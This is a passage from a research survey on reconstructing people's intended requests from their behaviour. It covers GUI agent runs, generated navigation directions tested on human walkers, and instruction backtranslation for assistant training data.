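People also erred mostly by being too general or by choosing the likelier of two reasons. One web task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the list had them, and it was also the cheapest. Nothing the person clicked before choosing it had to do with wheels, and both readers wrote that the task was to book the cheapest truck. The calculation from the restaurant booking cannot help here, because both requests lead to the same truck and make the clicks equally likely, so only the prior separates them. Far more people presumably want the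 cheapest truck than a particular wheel size, so the readers' guess was sensible, though wrong.

A run doesn't show the parts of a task that were already done when it began. One phone task was to turn WiFi on, but it was already on, so the run shows only somebody opening the WiFi settings, and the readers wrote "Show WiFi settings". Other tasks were to open an app, installing it first if necessary, and when the phone already had the app, the run shows only the app opening. Berkovitch and colleagues found that cases like these explained most of the phone runs where people wrote something more general than the recorded task. Better models can't recover such a task from the run alone. They could only guess at it from what people usually want, for example because people rarely open WiFi settings just to look at them.

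### Summarizing each screen first

Cohen and colleagues, who include most of the same team, wanted to use small models for this job because they can run on the phone, without sending screenshots to a server. Small models perform poorly when given a whole run at once, so they split the work into two parts.

First, a model looks at each step together with the screens before and after it. It lists what is relevant on the screen and what the person did, and it may also speculate about why. The system then discards the speculation. *Small models, big results* (Cohen and Halpern, 2026), a shorter account of the study for general readers, explains that a separate place for guesses makes the rest of the summary more complete, but passing the guesses on would confuse the next stage. A second model reads the summaries in order and writes the intent. The researchers trained this model on recorded tasks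 after removing any detail that the summaries did not contain, because otherwise it would have learned to make such details up.

They scored the results with a measure from *Bi-Fact* (Caduri, Efros and colleagues, 2025) that gives credit for partly correct answers. A language model breaks the new description and the recorded task into their smallest facts and checks each fact against the other description. Precision is the share of facts in the new description that the recorded task supports, and recall is the share of facts in the recorded task that the new description captures. If the task was to book a business-class flight to Paris and the model wrote "book a flight to Paris", precision is perfect but recall is lower because "business-class" is missing. The F1 score combines precision and recall. When Caduri and colleagues used this score to decide which pairs matched, it agreed only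 moderately with human judgments (a kappa of 0.51), although the other automatic measures they tried did worse.

On Mind2Web, the two-stage method raised a small Gemini model's F1 to 0.752, from 0.659 when it reasoned through the whole run at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 without the method. The small model's lead of 0.022 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation from rescoring the same answers (0.016), but its improvement of 0.093 is much larger. On AndroidControl, a larger and messier set of phone runs, the small model with the method scored about the same as the large model without it (0.630 and 0.634).

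Removing unseen details from the training tasks raised precision on Mind2Web from 0.756 to 0.814 but lowered recall from 0.773 to 0.746, so some of the details the model added without this step must have been right. Cohen and colleagues call such additions hallucinations, but in some cases the model may have learned what people usually want in that situation, which is the only way to get the WiFi task right.

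They also found that the summaries left out 16 percent of the facts in the recorded tasks, and that the second model dropped 18 percent of what remained. Of the facts in the finished descriptions, 8 percent had no basis in the summaries. Of the rest, 20 percent were in the summaries but not in the recorded task, so either the first model had misread the screen or the second had kept a detail that didn't matter to the task.

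Some of AndroidControl's recorded tasks can't be fully inferred from the run. One is "I'm hungry, order an olive pizza from DoorDash", where nothing in the run shows the hunger. Another is to delete all emails from a certain sender when there were none. Cohen and colleagues used a model to rewrite the tasks as plain commands, which removes the hunger but also some evidence of how people phrase requests. They then had experts write new descriptions for 100 runs. When these descriptions replaced the rewritten tasks as the reference, the two-stage method's F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.701 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.635 to 0.724.

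The researchers conclude that noise in the recorded tasks had lowered the scores. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a run shows. But the experts followed Berkovitch and colleagues' procedure and wrote their descriptions from the run, so they had much the same evidence as the models and would have missed the same invisible intents. If someone did want those emails deleted, a description that leaves this out is easier for a model to match but further from what the person wanted.

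### Annotators' tasks and people's own

In all three datasets, the annotators carried out tasks written for the dataset rather than pursuing needs of their own. They were executors, in the terms of the booking example, and readers recovered the annotators' instructions 80 percent of the time. Someone renting a truck for her own move would probably reveal more through her clicks, like the diner who books for herself, though she might also click around in ways that mislead a reader. The mix of tasks is also artificial, since Mind2Web's annotators aimed for variety rather than the things people most often want.

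A few newer datasets get closer to ordinary use. *FC-MIR* (2025) separates 50 runs by real users from runs by an agent, whose intents are fairly explicit, because the two may differ. For *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a phone manufacturer recorded 90 people using their own phones for up to two months. Whenever they switched apps, a box appeared for them to describe briefly what they were about to do. After training on this data, the best models divided the stream of actions into separate intents without a mistake, but their descriptions scored only about 0.5 for similarity to what people had written. This score compares sentences by meaning, with 1 for identical sentences, so it isn't comparable to a match rate. The weakest descriptions were mostly too general or left details out.

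Yan and colleagues tested only on real people's runs. A model trained only on invented users scored 0.35, lower than one trained on real runs. Scores were also lower for ten people whose data was left out of training, falling in one case from 0.50 to 0.37, perhaps because the models had partly learned the habits of particular users. Even this dataset can't show how people phrase requests, because the manufacturer rewrote their answers as concise task descriptions before sharing them.

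The other limit is the assumption that every run succeeded. Berkovitch and colleagues state this assumption and enforced it by discarding the 17 percent of sampled phone examples in which the run did not fulfil the recorded task. They also discarded about 5 percent of the web examples, some because of faulty screenshots. Outside the dataset, people give up, get interrupted and press the wrong button. A fulfilment check can then rule out the true task, as it would for the diner booked into Umi by mistake. Agents fail too, which matters when developers write new tasks for the agents' runs.

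Sometimes a person has no fixed task to complete. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked on open-ended projects in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. A person might move an element several times and then put it back, leaving the screen unchanged even though she has learned what she prefers. Repeated use of "undo" can mean that someone is confused or that she is carefully refining her work. The researchers used a model to extract people's immediate goals from what they said, checked the results, and tested other models on the video without sound. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the right goal from four options 71 percent of the time. It was right 65 percent of the time on a stricter test that required it to prefer the right goal to each of the three wrong ones separately.

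Those novices had to talk throughout so that researchers could learn what they wanted. *What Are You Really Trying to Do? (2026)* describes a system that infers goals from everyday computer use and lets people endorse, edit or reject them afterwards. The system uses those corrections when it next groups a person's actions into tasks, so that a rejected goal does not gain new support.

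## Generated route directions tested by people who follow them

Researchers can check a guess about what people wanted by asking them afterwards. When the reconstructed instruction is a set of directions through a building, researchers can also test the wording by giving the directions to a stranger and seeing where the stranger ends up.

Having people follow the generated directions is a stricter test than checking that the route fulfils them. Suppose a route starts in a room with three doors and goes out by the left one. The route fulfils "Leave the room", but a stranger who picks a door at random will usually pick the wrong one. In the notation of the restaurant booking, the test estimates π(y | u), the probability that a person given these words produces this output. It doesn't show whether a person would have worded the directions that way, or whether anyone wanted to make the trip.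 In the field's main dataset nobody did, because a program picked the routes.

### Directions for 178,000 unlabeled routes

In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent that could find its way through photographed houses by following written directions. They used the Room-to-Room dataset, which has 7,189 routes of about 10 meters, each with three sets of human-written directions averaging 29 words. Because this is not much data to learn from, they trained two models on it, a follower that turns directions into a route and a speaker that turns a route into directions.

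A program then sampled 178,000 more routes through the training buildings, and the speaker wrote directions for each. The follower trained first on the generated and human directions together, then on the human ones alone because the generated ones were noisy. In terms of the booking example, the speaker learns p(u | y), the probability of the words given the route, directly from examples, without separating how common an intent is from how people phrase it.

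An attempt counts as a success if it ends within 3 meters of the goal. In buildings outside the training data, the extra directions raised a basic follower's success rate from 19.9 to 24.6 percent, and using a quarter of them raised it to 22.8 percent. Within three years, nearly all the best agents were using generated directions in this way.

### Where people ended up

By then, nobody had checked whether people could follow the directions. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, had 37 English speakers make 11,886 attempts in a simulated first-person view of the houses, with three people trying each set of directions. They tested Speaker-Follower, a later generator called EnvDrop, and Crafty, a system that fills in sentence templates and had the advantage of a list of the objects actually present. For comparison, they also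 tested new human directions and copies of those directions damaged in three ways. After each attempt, the participant rated the directions from 1 (far too many mistakes) to 5 (none).

The main results are for 340 routes through "seen" buildings, which means that the two learned generators had trained on them, not that the walkers knew them:

| Directions | Average words | Reached goal | Rating |
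|---|---|---|---|
| human | 54 | 75.1% | 4.25 |
| human, steps dropped, repeated or reordered | 52 | 62.6% | 3.85 |
| human, direction words swapped | 55 | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| human, objects and places swapped | 55 | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Crafty | 71 | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3% | 3.64 |

On 783 routes in buildings new to the generators, people reached the goal 42.3 percent of the time with EnvDrop's directions and 35.8 percent of the time with Speaker-Follower's.

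The direction swaps made changes such as replacing "left" with "right" or "around", "up" with "down", and "into" with "out of". More than half of the walkers arrived anyway. A person who reads "turn right and wait by the couch" and sees the only couch on the left can work out what went wrong. Swapping the objects did more harm, perhaps because it removes the landmarks people use to correct a bad turn. The learned generators often made both kinds of error, confusing left with right and mentioning objects that weren't there.

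The human directions were also about twice as long as those from the learned generators, but length probably doesn't explain the gap. In a later test in *Less is More* (Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021), people following human directions averaging only 26 words succeeded 74.9 percent of the time.

People's ratings are an unreliable guide to how well directions work. People rated EnvDrop's directions higher than human-written ones with swapped direction words, 3.83 to 3.67, but reached the goal 11 percentage points less often with EnvDrop's. These raters had just tried to follow the directions, so they had more evidence than someone who only reads them.

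### Why directions that failed people still helped agents

So the agents had improved by training on directions that got people to the goal only about four times in ten. Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, looked into this by damaging the training data on purpose. Their main agent, HAMT, first trains on human directions and about a million generated ones (pretraining), then finishes on correct human directions. They changed what it read in the first stage and measured its success in new buildings:

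| Directions in pretraining | Success |
|---|---|
| intact | 57.8% |
| words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1% |
| all words shuffled | 55.9% |
| directions that belong to other routes | 51.8% |
| no pretraining | 45.8% |
| blank text | 27.2% |

Agents pretrained on directions to the wrong place still scored 6 points higher than agents with no pretraining. Much of the benefit came from the number of routes. Pretraining on the human data alone gave 53.7 percent and on the generated data alone 57.7 percent, but when the researchers cut the generated data to the size of the human set, the result fell to 53.5 percent. In part of pretraining, the agent fills in hidden parts of the views along a route, which it can practice whether or not the directions are correct. Training on correct human directions at the end then presumably teaches it what the words refer to.

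The quality of the directions does have some effect on how well agents perform. On Room-across-Room, a dataset with longer and more varied routes, shuffling all the words in pretraining lowered the success rate from 51.4 to 41.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to score how well directions fit a route. Agents trained on the highest-scoring generated directions did consistently better than agents trained on a random sample of the same size.

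An improvement in the agent is weak evidence that the instruction labels are right. A developer who reports an improvement should also train an agent on the same outputs with the instructions randomly reassigned, and attribute to the instructions only the difference between the two agents' performance. By that measure, correct pairing accounts for about half of HAMT's 12-point gain from pretraining.

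A speaker can also be trained to help the agent that follows its directions. *FOAM* (Dou and Peng, 2022) kept updating its speaker based on how well the follower did on labeled routes. This improved the follower, but the training signal did not depend on whether a person could use the directions.

### Why similar wording is a poor test

Developers usually score generated directions by comparing them with human directions for the same route. The standard measures BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr are based mainly on shared words and phrases. Across nine sets of directions, Zhao and colleagues found no correlation between any of these measures and how well people followed the directions.

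SPICE, which compares the objects and relations described in two texts, did better. Its scores correlated with success weighted by how direct the walker's path was, but the correlation with unweighted success was too uncertain to rely on. SPICE also worked only for averages over many directions. The scoring model and simulated walkers were more useful for picking the better of two individual sets of directions, but their results were still only weakly related to what people did.

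Changing one "left" to "right" in a person's route directions can send a walker into the wrong room, even though almost every word stays the same. Mentioning the lamp instead of the sofa changes more words but may do no harm. When Wang and colleagues replaced landmarks taken from people's own descriptions with landmarks their system had detected, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written directions, fell from 13.4 to 5.8. People's success rate in following the directions fell only from 63.3 to 61.5 percent.

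Another risk is that generators trained to maximize these scores learn to get high scores with poor sentences, as Gopinathan, Masek and colleagues (2024) warn in *Spatially-Aware Speaker for Vision-and-Language Navigation Instruction Generation*.

### Choosing directions by simulating a listener

The speaker in the rational speech act model chooses words by imagining how a listener would take them. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, applied this to instructions of several sentences, which have far too many possible wordings to list. Their base speaker, trained on human instructions, writes up to 20 candidates. A base listener, trained on the same data, then estimates how likely each candidate is to produce the intended actions. The system keeps the candidate with the highest value of

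P_L(actions | words)^λ × P_S(words | actions)^(1−λ)

where P_L comes from the listener, P_S comes from the speaker, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first factor favors words that are likely to work, and the second favors words that resemble what people wrote. For long instructions, the system does this one sentence at a time.

For one route along a hallway, the base speaker generated only an instruction to walk forward four times. The pragmatic speaker also mentioned the intersection with the bare concrete hall, so a person who started out facing the wrong way could notice the mistake.

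Online workers then tried to carry out the instructions in four simulated tasks, with three workers for each of 50 examples per task:

| Task | Base speaker | Pragmatic speaker | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking through hallways | 62.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| mixing colored beakers | 29.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| moving figures in a scene | 31.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| arranging shapes | 60.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |

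When the speaker model simulated a listener, people's accuracy in following its instructions rose by 12.4 to 46.0 points. BLEU fell slightly on the hallway and beaker tasks, one of which had the largest accuracy gain. Each accuracy figure comes from about 150 attempts, so this pragmatic speaker's 2-point lead over human writers in the hallways could easily be chance, but its 22-point lead on the shapes is harder to explain that way. In one example from the shapes task, the base speaker and the human writer both omitted where to put a shape back, but the pragmatic speaker included it.

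That helps anyone who has to follow the instructions. But people do leave such things out, so including them can make an instruction less like a real request, which is a drawback for someone reconstructing what a person would have said.

The same two models can also interpret instructions. In another hallway, the instruction was to walk along the blue carpet and pass two objects. The base listener took a long path that passed two objects and ended at a sofa, but the writer meant a shorter path that also passed two. The pragmatic listener chose the shorter path, because someone describing the longer one could more easily have said "go to the sofa".

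Suppose, for example, that the base listener gives the long path a probability of 0.6 and the short one 0.4. Suppose also that a speaker would use the "two objects" wording 10 percent of the time for the long path, because she would usually mention the sofa, and 50 percent of the time for the short path. With λ at one half, the long path scores √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.24, and the short path scores √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.45, so the pragmatic listener takes the short path and stops early.

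Suppose a log shows someone walking the long path, and a model has to write the missing directions. "Walk along the blue carpet and pass two objects" would satisfy a fulfilment check, but it would bring the base listener to the sofa only 60 percent of the time. "Go to the sofa" would do so almost always, and a person would also be more likely to have said it. Both factors favor the same instruction here, unlike in the case of the forgotten shape.

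With real instructions, simulating the speaker improved the listener by 9 to 11 points on multi-sentence hallway directions, but by at most about 2 points on the other three tasks. The Speaker-Follower agent used the same idea in photographed houses, proposing up to 40 routes for each set of directions and choosing among them mainly by the speaker's probabilities. This raised success in new buildings from 30.5 percent with the follower alone to 39.3 percent.

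### Whether newer generators have closed the gap

By 2016, generated directions were as good as human ones in simple simulated hallways. In *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation* (Daniele, Bansal and Walter, 2016), people reached the goal 4 percent more often with generated directions than with the human originals.

Photographed houses are a harder setting for generated directions. Wang and colleagues' generator, Marky-mT5, first picks out landmarks that a person might mention and then writes directions around them. On the 783 Room-to-Room routes in new buildings, people succeeded 70.8 percent of the time with its directions and 74.9 percent with human ones. They succeeded 42.0 percent of the time with Speaker-Follower's directions, several points more than in Zhao and colleagues' test, so success rates from different tests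 are only roughly comparable. Marky-mT5's directions were also longer than human ones, at 58 words compared with 26, and took walkers 70 seconds to follow instead of 52.

The gap was much wider on the longer routes of Room-across-Room, where people succeeded 61.5 percent of the time with the generated directions and 78.4 percent with the human ones. One cause is that the part of the system that writes the text sees only the chosen landmarks and not the rest of the room, so it can write "Leave the room" when there are several ways out. For a machine agent, the gap on these routes was less than one point, with a success rate of 55.7 percent on the generated directions and 56.5 percent on the human ones.

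That result makes it hard to interpret the tests of more recent models, which mostly rely on machine agents or on people's opinions. Dorbala, Chowdhury and Manocha (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Human-Like Wayfinding Instructions?*, had GPT-3.5 write directions from descriptions of images along a route. Of the people who watched a video of the route and read the directions, 73.3 percent believed that an agent could reach the right room by following them. The best of three machine agents reached the goal 16.3 percent of the time with these directions and 16.9 percent with human ones. Because this agent failed about five times in six with either set, its results are weak evidence about the quality of the directions.

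*LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding (2025)* reports that 49 percent of the directions a model wrote from indoor maps were judged incorrect, although many of the errors, such as naming two places along the way in the wrong order, would not have sent anyone off course. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation*, report an average quality rating of 5.2 out of 6 on a sample of 640 routes from a set of 117,048 instructions that a model wrote and people checked. Those are also ratings, and because people checked the instructions, they can't show how good the model was by itself.

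*VTInstructor* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result, from a model trained specifically to write directions from video with the path drawn onto the images as a colored ribbon. On Room-to-Room routes in new buildings, a machine agent reached the goal 63.3 percent of the time with the model's directions and 61.6 percent with human ones. It did much worse with directions from three general models, all since superseded, that were given only a few examples. It reached the goal 48.6 percent of the time with Qwen3.5-Plus, 35.9 percent with GPT-5.4 and 21.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6.

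Part of that lead may come from style. VTInstructor was trained on the same kind of human directions, and its training rewarded similarity to them on BLEU and related measures. An agent trained on such directions may follow them better than equally clear directions that are worded differently. The results also support the earlier warning about BLEU, since Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same score on its four-word version but led the agent to the goal 45.5 and 21.7 percent of the time. SPICE ranked the 13 generators in much the same order as the agent's success rate did.

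Yang and colleagues also asked three people to judge directions for 50 room tours from YouTube. The judges rated VTInstructor's directions 4.35 out of 5 for how easily a newcomer could follow them, and GPT-5.4's 2.29. But they saw images from the route while rating, and nobody had to find the way using the directions.

None of these newer results shows that generated directions are now as good as human ones, though they may well be. In 2021, Wang and colleagues also found that a machine agent did equally well with both, yet people were still getting lost on the same routes.

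Generated directions may work as well as people's and still not be what people would say. In Dorbala and colleagues' study, 43.3 percent of participants thought the generated directions differed from the ones they had written themselves for the same video, often because they had chosen other landmarks. *Robots Ask the Way (2026)* compared the two more directly by asking 20 people to direct a robot in situations where a language model had already written directions. People's directions were simpler and often left out exact distances or times. With people's directions, the robot found the person it was looking for slightly less often than with the model's (72 percent against 78), but it completed slightly more of its tasks overall (23 percent against 20).

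## Web pages paired with generated instructions

People can test route directions by following them. Web pages are harder to test, because a page like the kettle paragraph was online before any request existed, and its author has probably never heard from most of its readers. Developers have nevertheless turned hundreds of thousands of such pages into training data for chat assistants since 2023.

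The usual method is instruction backtranslation, in which developers train a model to predict an instruction from a text, run it on web pages, and use the resulting pairs as training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) named it in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They took the idea from machine translation, where developers who lack paired sentences take a sentence that a person wrote in the target language and have a model produce a source sentence for it. A correct source sentence nearly always exists because it only has to mean the same thing as the target sentence, but a page and a request don't share a meaning, and for some pages there may be no request that anyone would make.

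### Building Humpback's training data

Li and colleagues began with 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote both the requests and the replies. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model LLaMA on these pairs to answer a request (the forward model) and another to learn p(instruction | text), the probability of a request given the reply (the backward model).

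Next they cut web pages into self-contained segments of 600 to 3,000 characters, each under its own heading, and used the backward model to write an instruction for each of the 502,133 segments. The forward model then rated every pair from 1 to 5. They trained a better forward model on the seeds and the top-rated pairs, and used it to rate all the pairs again. They trained the final model, Humpback, on the seeds and the 41,821 pairs (about 8 percent) rated highest in the second round.

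Humpback did well for its time. With GPT-4 as the judge, its 65-billion-parameter version beat an older OpenAI model on 84 percent of test requests, compared with 72 percent for a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from Open Assistant.

Without the rating step, adding more pairs did not improve the model, and it sometimes made the model worse when the researchers also left out the seeds. With only highly rated pairs, performance rose steadily as the number of pairs grew. The highly rated pairs were no better than the same number of human-written pairs, but the two kinds together did much better than the seeds alone.

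The ratings also changed how long the instructions were:

| Pairs | Number | Average instruction length (characters) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| human seeds | 3,200 | 148 | 322 |
| all generated | 502,133 | 352 | 134 |
| rated 4 or higher | 195,043 | 206 | 298 |
| rated 4.5 or higher | 41,821 | 115 | 175 |

The human requests vary greatly in length, which suggests many short ones and a few very long ones, while the unfiltered generated instructions cluster around 350 characters. The top-rated generated instructions are much closer to the human average, although nobody told the model to prefer short ones. Perhaps a page is more likely to satisfy a short request completely because there are fewer requirements to miss.

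### What the ratings measure

Li and colleagues told the rating model that it was looking at an instruction from a user and a candidate answer, and asked it to grade from 1 to 5 whether the answer was "a good example of how AI Assistant should respond". A 1 is for answers that are incomplete, off-topic or promotional, and a 2 is for those that cover most of the request. A 3 is for helpful answers that read like a blog post or a search result. A 4 or 5 is for complete, focused answers that sound like an assistant.

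Every grade describes the answer. The model has to take the request as given, and no grade depends on whether a person would have made it. The ratings therefore combine how well the answer fulfils the request with a judgment of its tone, and leave out the request's wording and intent.

The models are not very accurate at selecting good pairs. One researcher labeled 250 pairs by hand and found 20 percent of them good. Only 52 percent of the pairs that the second-round model selected from this set were good, and it missed more than half of the good ones. (GPT-4, given the same job, was right about 88 percent of the pairs it selected.) Training on the selected pairs still helped.

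The method did not help when Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it for *REInstruct* with a smaller model and different web pages, which they had already filtered for quality. In the first round, the model rated about half the pairs 5 and the other half 4. In the second, it rated nearly all of them 5, so filtering by rating removed almost nothing. The resulting model beat the older OpenAI model 49 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a model trained on the seeds alone.

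In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same rating prompt on a new set of pages and published examples rated 5, 3 and 1. The instruction "write a press release for apple announcing the acquisition of shazam", paired with a one-sentence press release, got a 5. "Why doesn't anybody ride the train in San Jose?", paired with a blog post that answers it at length, got a 3. A question about when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it made any recordings there, got a 1. The page answers both parts, but only after congratulating a conductor on an unrelated award. A person could easily have asked any of the three, and the San Jose question sounds the most like something a person would type, so the ratings seem to follow the tidiness of the page.

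Even a tidy web page doesn't sound like an assistant, so Li and colleagues added a tag to each training example. They put "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." after the seed instructions and "Answer with knowledge from web search." after the generated ones. This technique, too, comes from machine translation, where developers mark model-produced sentences. The tags let a model learn from web pages without always imitating their style. Humpback did best when it received both sentences at once, winning 66 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a model trained and used without tags. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the advantage is uncertain. The tag identifies the answer's source only roughly, since nobody did a web search, and it doesn't mark the instruction as a guess.

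### A request that nobody made

The backward model learned from conversations in which one person asked for something and another, like the executor in the restaurant booking example, saw the request and replied. A person writing a web page usually has no such request to answer. She writes for her own purposes and for readers she can only imagine. Given her page, the backward model in effect estimates what an Open Assistant user would have asked if the page had been the reply.

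That estimate always exists, however far-fetched the "if". For any text at all, the probabilities p(instruction | text) add up to 1. Bayes' theorem produces them by dividing by the total probability that the text would arise as a reply to anything:

p(y) = Σ p(w) S(u | w) π(y | u)

where the sum runs over every intent *w* and instruction *u*. For a page that no request would plausibly lead to, p(y) is tiny, and this is exactly the warning a developer would want. Dividing by it removes the warning, and the model writes a confident instruction all the same.

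One of Li and colleagues' own examples shows what can go wrong. A business called Inclusive Sports Coaching describes its one-to-one programs, recommends 8 or 12 sessions, and promises a progress report halfway through, which parents often pass on to physiotherapists and teachers. The backward model wrote a request in the voice of the owner, who says she coaches people with disabilities and wants materials to give to parents who enquire. The request ends, "What do you recommend I include in these materials?"

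The instruction is worded very well, since people do explain their situation to an assistant this way, and small business owners do want such advice. But the page doesn't discuss what should go into the materials, although it could serve as the materials itself. The word "recommend" may have misled the model that wrote the instruction, because the coaches on the page recommend sessions to families. In the training pair, those words come from the assistant, so a model trained on it learns to reply as though it ran the business. A parent comparing coaches might have asked what the program involves, and the page does answer that. Even then, the instruction would leave out the page's purpose, which is to win customers.

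Leaving that out is sometimes harmless. Chen and colleagues give the example of a page on polishing scratched windows, probably written to bring in business, that ends by suggesting a glass company for anything worse. Their model's instruction was "How do I remove scratches from windowpanes?", which plenty of people must have asked and which shows no trace of the page's commercial purpose. Another page gives general advice on preparing for cosmetic surgery, and its instruction was "What preparation should I do if I am going under the knife in Oregon?" None of the advice is specific to Oregon. The page presumably mentions the state to attract people searching for a local surgeon, and the state got into the instruction in the same way as the 120 words got into the kettle instruction.

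Chen and colleagues tried to avoid such pages by filtering the text first. They removed pages with many words like "we" and "my", with punctuation common in advertisements, or with several words in capitals. They kept only pages with between four and ten paragraphs that open with a command or an "-ing" verb, which leaves mostly how-to advice. The filtering makes good answers easier to find, but it also changes the prior over intents, because people ask assistants for much more than how-to advice.

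### Rewriting the answer to fit

Nguyen and colleagues added a step after the ratings. They gave a chat model the generated instruction together with the page and had it rewrite the page as a direct answer, copying where possible and trying not to add facts. They then trained models of two sizes on different versions of the data and compared their answers with those of the same older OpenAI model:

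| Training data | Win rate, 7 billion parameters | Win rate, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| top-rated pages, unchanged | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| all pages, rewritten | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| top-rated pages, rewritten | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting every page helped more than discarding the badly rated ones. Rewriting had a larger effect for Chen and colleagues. Adding 8,000 unchanged pages to the seeds lowered their model's win rate from 62 to 49 percent, while adding the rewritten versions raised it to 64 percent.

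The rewriting model produced better data when it had the page. When Nguyen and colleagues had the chat model answer 25,600 of the instructions without it, the resulting data produced a win rate of 87.6 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for rewritten pages. Asked about the Chicago orchestra without the page, the model described a tour in 1971 and a recording that won a Grammy. With the page, it correctly gave the date as 1990. But the model did not always keep to the page. It expanded the one-sentence press release to several paragraphs and added quotations from the chief executives of Apple and Shazam.

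Rewriting changes the output to fit the instruction. The chat model receives the instruction before it writes, so its answer is a reply to that instruction. Nobody revises the instruction, though, and an unnatural one becomes harder to spot. For example, the rewritten surgery advice opens by addressing people who are "going under the knife in Oregon", although the state is irrelevant.

### Comparisons with instructions people wrote

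To test the instructions separately from their answers, Nguyen and colleagues took 12,800 instructions from each of several collections and had one chat model write new answers to replace the originals. They then trained a small model on each set. Backtranslated instructions produced better models than Alpaca and Self-Instruct, two collections largely written by language models, but worse models than ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share.

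The human requests averaged 264 tokens, compared with 69 for the backtranslated ones. When the researchers removed the longest human requests to make the averages about equal, the rest lost some of their lead but were still better training material. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage. The human requests also covered a wider range of phrases and topics, which may have contributed. The experiment measures how useful instructions are for training, so it is only indirect evidence about how people phrase requests.

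In *MURI*, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025) created training data for languages that few models handle well. They translated each web page into English, had a language model write an English instruction for it, and translated only the instruction back. This gave them 1.7 million pairs in 194 languages, each containing a text that a person had written in that language. Native speakers have rated instructions produced this way.

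Speakers of 13 languages then rated 100 pairs each on how well the instruction and text fitted together, whether the language of each was correct, whether the instruction could be answered without further context, and whether it was in a suitable form for a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the instructions averaged 0.94 for correctness and 0.75 for fit, which ranged from 0.55 in Korean to 0.85 in Vietnamese. In Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, 60 percent of the instructions weren't in the form of a question or request, compared with at most 11 percent in any other language.

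Köksal and colleagues conclude that the data is "highly idiomatic" in many languages, but the raters mainly confirmed that the instructions are grammatical and use the right words. The researchers give "Describe the history of the Al-Azhar Mosque" as a typical instruction from the Arabic data. It is correct, but it sounds like an exam question. The raters were well placed to judge whether a speaker of the language would ask for this, or ask in this way, but none of the five criteria covered this.

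The same paper compares generated instructions with human ones. The researchers took answers from Dolly, a collection in which people wrote both the instructions and the answers, had several models guess the instructions, and asked another model to choose between each guess and the original. The judge preferred the best model's guess or called a tie 70 percent of the time. Köksal and colleagues read this as a sign of quality, and in a sense it is. But if the aim is to recover what somebody asked, the original is right by definition, so the judge's preference doesn't measure recovery. The guess also has an unfair advantage, because the model can fit it to the answer, while the person had to ask without knowing what the answer would be.

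Some requests can't be recovered from a finished text because it leaves out part of the situation in which someone made them. People often paste in an article and ask for a summary, for example, but the summary doesn't contain the article. Köksal and colleagues removed every instruction containing "summarize" or "translate" because the source text was missing.

### Whether a round trip can detect the wrong intent

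Several newer methods check an instruction by giving it to a model and comparing the reply with the original text. *Cycle-Instruct* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies entirely on such round trips and uses no seed pairs. It treats any paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer, and has a model tidy up both. A forward model answers the questions, and a backward model learns to recover the questions from those answers. The backward model then writes instructions for the real answer paragraphs, and the forward model learns to recover the paragraphs from those instructions.

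In the last step, the models reconstruct the original half of every pair from the generated half, and the system discards the 5 percent of pairs with the worst reconstructions. This raised average test scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points on three general datasets and made almost no difference on a fourth, Dolly.

An example from Dolly shows how much a reconstructed instruction can differ from the original. A person asked for seven animals to be sorted into two-legged and four-legged, and the answer lists each animal with its number of legs. Ordinary backtranslation produced the instruction "Write a program that prints the number of legs of a given animal." After two rounds of Cycle-Instruct, the instruction was to sort words such as "dog" and "swim" into nouns and verbs. Shen and colleagues present this as progress because the model has recovered the type of task, sorting a list into classes. But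 the original answer doesn't fulfil the new instruction. A round trip ought to catch this mistake, since a model that followed the instruction would return nouns and verbs.

A round trip would probably catch the coaching page too, because a request for advice on brochures should lead to advice on brochures. But it would miss a wrong intent that leads to the same output, because it tests only the executor's term from the booking example, π(y | u), and leaves out the prior over intents and the speaker model. The person who wanted 12-inch wheels and the person who wanted the cheapest truck end up with the same truck, so both instructions pass.

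Round trips can also reject correct instructions. Suppose we know the true request behind every booking at Umi. By the earlier calculation, 49 percent asked for Umi, 37 percent for any sushi restaurant and 15 percent for any restaurant. The check runs each request through the agent again and keeps it only if the agent books Umi. Every request for Umi passes, but only a quarter of the requests for any sushi restaurant and a twentieth of the requests for any restaurant do. The check throws out 41 percent of these correct labels, and 83 percent of those that remain are requests for Umi. A developer who trusted the check would greatly overestimate how often people ask for a specific restaurant.

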